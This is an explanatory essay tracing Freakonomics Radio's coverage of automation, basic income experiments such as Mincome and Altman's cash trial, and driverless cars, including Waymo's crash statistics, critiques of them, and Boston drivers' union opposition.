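Three of the guests had published different views of that threat. Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, had argued with Andrew McAfee in *The Second Machine Age* (2014) that digital technology would make society much richer but could still leave many people worse off. They favoured topping up low earnings over paying everyone, because they wanted people to keep working. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University thought the most important inventions were in the past. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he described computers replacing workers gradually over decades, without a sudden wave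 of unemployment. Sam Altman, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced a basic income study in a January 2016 post. He wrote that he was "fairly confident" some national version would come as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created enormous wealth. If Gordon was right, there would be less need for such a scheme and also less new wealth to pay for it.

Evelyn Forget, an economist at the University of Manitoba, brought evidence from Mincome, an experiment that the Canadian and Manitoba governments ran from 1974 to 1979. In the small farming town of Dauphin, any household with a low enough income could take part. A family with no other income received a guaranteed amount, and each dollar it earned reduced the payment by 50 cents, so payments stopped once earnings reached twice the guarantee. The governments ended the experiment without a full analysis. Decades later,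 Forget used health insurance records to compare Dauphin's residents with similar people elsewhere in the province.

Her 2011 paper, *The Town with No Poverty*, reports that hospital admissions fell 8.5% relative to the comparison group, especially for injuries and mental health problems. More teenagers also stayed on for the last year of school. The effect on work is less settled. An early analysis of Mincome, mainly of families in Winnipeg, found that men cut their hours by about 1% and women by 3% to 5%. But David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner (2017) estimated that labour market participation in Dauphin fell by about 11 percentage points. They attributed nearly a third of the drop to living in a town where everyone could get the money, an effect that a trial on scattered individuals would miss. Jobs were still available in Dauphin, so the experiment can't show how people would live on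 cash alone.

Freakonomics Radio reissued the episode on 17 September 2025 with a milder description, in which only "some of those jobs may be wiped out" and basic income is "a potential solution". By then, machines could do far more than in 2016. The reissue lists a news report on the trial Altman had backed.

That trial gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, with 2,000 others as a control group, according to JBizNews. The outlet calls it a $14 million study, but the payments alone came to $36 million. Elizabeth Rhodes, the trial's research director, said in Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* that "the average effects across outcomes were limited". Recipients spent the money mainly on basic needs and were more financially secure, but their physical health did not improve significantly. JBizNews is right that the money didn't kill the work ethic, but the researchers'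 2024 paper found that recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the control group, were two percentage points less likely to be in the labour market, and earned about $1,500 a year less, excluding the payments. These reductions are modest for $12,000 a year, but large enough to matter if a whole country made them.

Altman told a podcaster in July 2025 that he was still "kind of excited" about basic income, Quartz reports. He later told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that he no longer believed in the idea "as much as I once did". Thompson was interviewing him for a series called "The Most Interesting Thing in AI", and The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* dates the remarks to 30 April 2026. According to AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*, he said a fixed payment was useful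 but people would need a share in the gains as income shifted from labour to capital.

In July he was suggesting that leading AI companies give the US government 5% of their shares, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. For every trillion dollars the companies are worth, that stake would be worth $50 billion, or a one-time sum of about $150 per American. It would have to grow enormously to replace anyone's wages, and meanwhile it would give the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates.

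### Andrew Yang's timetable

Andrew Yang centred his presidential campaign on basic income. Freakonomics Radio interviewed him in January 2019, and a volunteer who organised a Manhattan rally named Freakonomics as one of two podcasts that had introduced her to him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Andrew Yang will give you $1,000 a month if he’s elected*.

During the campaign, Yang told WBUR (2019) that four million manufacturing jobs had already gone and that the losses would spread to shops, call centres and fast food before reaching truck drivers. In Crooked Media's *Andrew Yang on the universal basic income*, he expected 30% of malls and stores to close within four years and robot trucks to arrive in five to ten years. He estimated that automated freight would save $168 billion a year, enough to justify enormous investment.

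His remedy was a "freedom dividend" of $1,000 a month. Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018) says a 10% value-added tax would fund it. Paying the dividend to about 235 million adult citizens would cost $2.8 trillion a year. American consumers spent about $14 trillion in 2018, so the tax would have raised at most half the cost, even with no exemptions. Yang also planned to count existing benefits against the dividend and expected the dividend to speed up growth.

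The predicted job losses have mostly not happened on schedule so far. Retail employed about as many Americans in 2024 as before the pandemic, nearly 16 million. The number of customer service representatives was almost the same in 2023 as in 2018, and the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.8 million to just over 2 million. Yang was right that driverless trucks would come, and the company Aurora began using them to haul freight in Texas in 2025, but there are too few of them on too few routes to have displaced the workforce. His premise that automation had caused the losses in manufacturing was also shaky, because a substantial part of them came from Chinese imports.

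*Andrew Yang Still Wants To Give You $1,000* (Crooked Media, July 2026) asked whether Yang had been ahead of his time. His warning had centred on truck drivers, but a technology that writes and codes revived interest in his proposal.

### A claim on the wealth, and a reason to get up

Autor saw a problem even if machines made people richer on average. Most people's largest asset is their ability to work, which he valued at one to five million dollars over a career. "Our system of income distribution is primarily based on the scarcity of labor," he said. If a $1,000 machine could do Dubner's job, society would be richer because it would get the same programmes for almost nothing. But Dubner would have nothing scarce left to sell, and listeners and the machine's owners would get the gain, without anyone behaving badly. This worry explains why Altman moved from cash towards ownership, since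 people whose labour no longer earns money need some other claim on what the machines produce.

Autor thought a guaranteed minimum income was morally right, but he worried about incentives and cited Saudi Arabia as a place where many people don't feel they need to work. People who lose jobs, he said, also lose their identity and "an organizing principle" for their lives. Dubner wondered whether that view just reflected America's Calvinist tradition, and whether working for a purpose might seem antiquated in four generations. "No, I can't imagine it!" Autor answered, then allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. He said the purpose needn't be paid employment, but pleasure alone wouldn't be enough. Dubner pointed out that an MIT professor was unlikely to want to spend his days on pottery and yoga. Autor agreed, and admitted he was speaking from the gut and not as an economist.

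Dubner's objection is a good one. Someone who loses a job while the neighbours keep theirs loses income and standing as well as a routine, so the misery of the unemployed is poor evidence of how people would feel in a society where hardly anyone needs a job. Retired people are a better comparison in one respect, but they have a career behind them. Acemoglu, quoted by Quartz, worries about power. He compares basic income to Roman "bread and circuses", handouts that keep people quiet without giving them economic opportunity or a political voice.

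### Young workers in 2026

By 2026 economists could look for AI's effects in employment records. Brynjolfsson, the guest from 2016, published *No Widespread Displacement* in August with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October the Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, explains at least part of the decline.

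The American and French results fit what Autor saw at the insurance company, where the loss fell mainly on people the firm didn't hire. They are not yet evidence of lasting technological unemployment. Young people who don't become programmers may become nurses, and a gap in one group of occupations doesn't show how many did. The records also cover less than four years. To show a lasting loss, researchers would need to follow the same people into their thirties and find them still out of work, or out of the labour market, more often than earlier generations were.

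The gap has opened among the young, which matters because towns hit by the China shock recovered through people starting their careers in other kinds of work. The young may do so again, and they have more time to retrain than a laid-off machinist of 50. But if AI closes off entry-level jobs in many occupations at once, they will have fewer alternatives than young people in those towns did.

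## Driverless cars, road deaths and drivers' jobs

Freakonomics Radio's first coverage of driverless cars, in 2013, was about road deaths and hardly mentioned people who drive for a living.

### Dubner's ride in Pittsburgh

In the spring of 2013, Dubner rode in a Cadillac SUV that steered and braked for itself. He rode with Raj Rajkumar, who co-directed a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that General Motors helped to fund, and the engineers John Dolan and Jarrod Snider. They had hidden lasers, radars, cameras and computers behind the bumpers and inside the body. The sensors tracked what was around the car, and the computers determined where and how it drove. According to Marketplace's *Baby, you can program my (driverless) car*, the car avoided obstacles, took its turn at four-way stops and handled other test cars that behaved erratically.

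After riding in a driverless car for about 20 minutes on a track built over an old steel plant, Dubner wrote on the Freakonomics blog, "What was most remarkable, to me at least, was how unremarkable it felt." He realised that ordinary cars already contained much of the technology. Such a short, calm ride is weak evidence of safety, because Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death.

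He argued that the technology could greatly reduce the 34,000 deaths a year on American roads, most of which he put down to human error. He also told Marketplace listeners that cars shuttling people from one errand to the next would need fewer parking spaces, and that personal car insurance would change once nobody was driving. Three years earlier, the blog post *To Solve Our Problems on the Road* (Freakonomics, 2010) had suggested that driverless cars could also reduce traffic jams. People can see that the car ahead is slowing but misjudge how quickly, so they brake too hard, and so does everyone behind them. The design podcast 99% Invisible pointed to an opposing effect, since people who can sleep or work in a car may accept longer commutes.

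The human-error argument is weaker than it seems because computers can make errors too. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in 2020 that driverless cars would prevent only about a third of crashes if their only advantages were seeing better than people and never getting drunk or drowsy. To prevent most of the rest, the cars would also have to put safety ahead of their passengers' wish to arrive quickly.

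"The Most Dangerous Machine", from December 2013, returned to road deaths but noted that driving had never been safer. In the early 1920s, about 24 Americans died for every 100 million miles driven, and by 2013 the figure was about 1.1. People did all the driving over that period, so the 95% drop came from better cars, roads, laws and medical care. Driverless cars don't seem to have been a main subject. Carol Jean Lambert Books' *The Most Dangerous Machine* describes the episode as being about automobile safety, and a Freakonomics post that week named the spring broadcast as the one on driverless vehicles.

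### Ticket-sellers and professional drivers

Dubner discussed jobs in the first of two blog posts from the summer of 2013 that raised the subject. He wrote it after a train crash in Spain killed at least 80 people and an airliner crashed in San Francisco. He asked how long it would be before people distrusted human drivers rather than computers. He also recalled queuing at Spanish stations to buy tickets from a person. Whenever he asked why there was no machine, he was told it was to protect jobs, which he found "understandable, if unsatisfying" in a country with 27% unemployment. He wondered how far such a country would resist new technology "purely on employment grounds", even if the gains to everyone else were large.

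Neither crash supported replacing people as strongly as he supposed. The Spanish train took a bend at more than twice the speed limit. Automatic braking on that stretch could have slowed it with the driver still in the cab, so the technology would have complemented the driver's work. After the San Francisco crash, investigators found that the pilots had relied too heavily on automatic controls they didn't fully understand.

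The other post followed a series of bus crashes in Kenya. Dubner quoted a World Health Organization official who said that Africa had 2% of the world's registered vehicles and 16% of its road deaths. The barriers he listed to driverless cars included lawsuits, people's distrust of computers, and professional drivers, who "all over will protest the loss of jobs". He was right about the protests, but he treated the drivers as an obstacle and didn't ask what they would do if they lost their jobs. Driverless cars are also unlikely to reach Kenya early. A robotaxi, a driverless car that passengers hail by app, costs as much as $150,000 by some estimates, and Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's robotaxis run only on city roads mapped in advance.

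### Nissan's 2020 and Ford's Argo AI

In the Kenya post, Dubner reported that Nissan hoped to have autonomous vehicles on the market by 2020. His own, looser forecast was that he wouldn't be shocked if his grandchildren thought of driving as something cavemen did. Nissan missed its date. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's driverless car project day to day, said in 2015 that he was determined his 11-year-old son would never need a licence, and he missed his goal too. In 2020 Google's spin-off Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Arizona, but people could only ride in the cars, not buy them.

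In November 2018, Dubner interviewed Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, who said the preferred term was now "self-driving system" rather than "autonomous". Hackett agreed with Dubner that "autonomous" was a little too scary. According to The Auto Channel, he also disliked the word because it made the vehicle "the celebrant", when Ford wanted the attention on the people inside. Hackett hoped to make money from data on the 100 million people who ride in Fords, but Dubner doubted that Ford could compete with Facebook and Google at that.

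People had reason to be scared. Eight months earlier, an Uber test car had killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Most reports blamed the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show. But Freakonomics Radio's *Are Human Drivers Finally Obsolete?* (2026) adds that the car failed to identify Herzberg for 5.6 seconds and didn't slow down during that time. Uber's safety drivers had to take over more than once every 13 miles, compared with once every 5,600 miles at Waymo, and Uber had recently cut its crews from two people to one.

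Ford had promised a driverless taxi by 2021 and committed $1 billion to a Pittsburgh start-up, Argo AI. The two companies were testing cars in Miami at the time of the interview, according to SAFE's podcast episode *Sherif Marakby, President & CEO, Ford Autonomous Vehicles LLC* (2018). Five months later, Hackett said publicly that Ford had overestimated how soon such cars would arrive. Volkswagen joined as a second backer, but both carmakers withdrew in October 2022 and Argo closed. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and returned to building systems that assist a human driver rather than replace one.

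In the 2021 robot episode, Autor noted the gap between the hype about driverless cars and the cars actually on the road. This was fair at the time, since Waymo's public service ran only in the suburbs of Phoenix.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

By March 2026, robotaxis were operating in ten American cities. Waymo publishes safety figures for the five areas where it has driven most: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles there with nobody in the driver's seat.

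| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The top row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Its cars also had 93% fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists.

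Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rates by dividing the number of crashes police recorded in the same counties by the miles people drove there, leaving out freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, they give more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, which favors Waymo, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

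The researchers can't adjust for time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The comparison also includes everyone on the road, even drunk drivers and teenagers. Waymo says there are no public data good enough to compare its cars with taxi and ride-hailing drivers, whom robotaxis would replace first. If those drivers crash less than average, replacing them would save fewer people than the table suggests.

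### Why the evidence on deaths is thin

Zipper (2026) collected the doubts of independent researchers in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, said Waymo's cars had mostly kept to streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Leaving freeways out of the human figures corrects for much of this difference, but the results then don't cover freeway driving. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon pointed out that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for around half of their mileage in California, so there are fewer people in the car to get hurt. This may make the overall injury figures look better, but it can't explain why the cars hit so few pedestrians.

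Other objections are harder to answer. Waymo changes its software often, and Koopman thinks the count of safe miles should start again after each major update. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. The same month, many of its cars froze at San Francisco junctions during a power cut. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants to know how much the remote human helpers contribute. Liu, who is "quite confident" that driverless cars will eventually be safer, still wants an unbiased analysis and controlled experiments. Waymo replies that it publishes its crash and location data, and its methods have passed peer review, but its own staff co-wrote the main studies.

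Deaths are a separate problem because they are rare. When Zipper wrote, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes. From these figures, Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated a worse death rate than the American average of one per 80 million miles. The calculation is unfair to Waymo. In one of the crashes, a speeding driver hit a line of stationary cars that included an empty Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and a second car then struck the rider. The national average spreads a death in a multi-car crash over the miles driven by every car involved, while Raifman counted it against Waymo's miles alone.

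Even a fair calculation would show little so far, because Waymo has driven too few miles. At the national rate, the 200 million miles it had driven by March 2026 would bring 2.5 deaths. A fleet half as deadly as average would still have about a one-in-three chance of two or more deaths over that distance. A widely cited RAND study put the minimum distance needed for a comparison at about 275 million miles, but only for a fleet with no deaths. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take 2 billion miles. At the 4 million miles a week Waymo has reported, reaching that total would take more than eight years, or less if the fleet keeps growing. Waymo's own safety research director accepts that there isn't enough mileage yet to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

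Zipper also argues that safer cars may not reduce road deaths, because pleasant rides will lead people to travel more. How much this matters depends on how much safer the cars are. If driverless cars replaced all human driving, total travel would have to grow fivefold to cancel out an 80% cut in deaths per mile, but only by 25% to cancel out a 20% cut.

He also argues that there are better ways to prevent deaths. Americans are several times more likely to die in a crash than people in other rich countries, and those countries got their lower rates with human drivers. Freakonomics Radio has covered some of these alternatives. In *Season 5, Episode 25*, the show asked whether it was time to embrace the roundabout. According to the Federal Highway Administration, replacing traffic lights with a roundabout cuts crashes that cause injury or death by 78%. That is close to Waymo's improvement, though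 only at the junctions that get one. In a 2023 episode on pedestrian deaths, the planning scholar Kelcie Ralph said that in most cities about 80% of crashes happen on 15% to 20% of the roads, according to Rutgers' *Dr. Kelcie Ralph Interviewed on Freakonomics* (2023). Rebuilding those roads would put no driver out of work. But it would take public money and political will, while Waymo's investors pay for its cars.

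### Boston's drivers

In March 2026, Freakonomics Radio rebroadcast a two-part series on driverless cars from the podcast Search Engine. In the introduction, Dubner told Search Engine's host, PJ Vogt, "I've been anti-human driver for about 50 years now." He brought up the Pittsburgh ride again and said the car was "so plainly better" at driving than he was. Vogt came to a similar view in San Francisco. He cites a J.D. Power survey in which 76% of people who had taken a robotaxi trusted the technology, compared with 20% of those who had not. Some of that gap must exist because nervous people avoid the cars.

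In 2013, Dubner mentioned drivers in half a sentence. The second part, Search Engine's *The Trial of the Driverless Car* (2026), is largely about them, but Vogt's team did that reporting, and Dubner's introduction stays close to his old position.

The episode opens with a Boston driver of 30 years' experience. When Uber arrived in 2011, he saw that it would kill the taxi trade and went to work for the company, handing out 200 phones a week to new recruits. As the pay got worse, he helped to organise a drivers' union. He told Vogt that Uber came to kill the taxi business but Waymo came "to kill the drivers", so he saw nothing he could join this time.

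Boston's city council held two hearings in 2025 on a proposal to require a human in the driver's seat of every driverless car, which would in effect have banned robotaxis. The Teamsters, the largest American drivers' union, joined app drivers in opposing Waymo. They expected driverless vans and trucks to follow the taxis. One Teamster said he had found a man unconscious from an overdose on his route and got help, and that a Waymo would have treated the man as an obstacle to avoid. Councillor Benjamin Weber objected that Waymo had mapped the streets without consulting residents, according to Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*.

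Councillor Julia Mejia asked Waymo's Matt Walsh what job title a displaced driver could expect at the company, and he declined to speculate. Another Waymo manager later pointed Vogt to an estimate of one new job, such as cleaning or repairs, for every five robotaxis. If each car does the work of just one full-time driver, passengers would have to take five times as many rides to keep the number of jobs the same. Cheaper fares may raise demand, but it is unlikely to rise fivefold.

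In GBH's *What will it take for driverless taxis to come to Boston* (2026), Vogt put the number of ride-hailing drivers in Boston at about 75,000. Far fewer make a career of it. A 2018 study he cites found that the average Uber driver stays for three months. With turnover that fast, much of the loss would fall on people who never start the job, as it did at Autor's insurance company. The union's members have more to lose, since driving is their profession and many drivers still owe money on their cars.

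Carl Richardson, who is almost completely blind, gave the strongest reply to the unions at the hearings, and it was also about work. He has turned down jobs because he couldn't get to them, and he said drivers refuse to take him and his guide dog at least once a week. He waited nearly four hours to speak at the first hearing, and by then all the councillors but the chair had left. He brought more disabled people to the next one. Mejia suggested that Waymo was using them. Richardson answered that nobody had told him what to say, and that he didn't care if the company made a profit as long as he could get around.

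So the resistance Dubner had expected from countries like Spain appeared in Democratic-run American cities, though not "purely on employment grounds". In a poll GBH reported in April, almost three in four Massachusetts voters opposed driverless vehicles, citing safety as well as jobs among their main reasons. The council never voted on its proposal. State legislators took up rival bills, one to allow driverless cars and one to require a human at the wheel, and Waymo was still testing in Boston in July, according to GBH's *Is Boston ready for self-driving cars* (2026).

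Vogt wanted the unions to bargain while they still had the power to delay the cars. His model is the West Coast dockers, whose employers could bring in new machinery if they paid into a fund that guaranteed existing workers against layoffs and let them retire early. The dockers had a contract and an employer to bargain with, whereas Boston's app drivers were still forming their union and aren't employed by Waymo.
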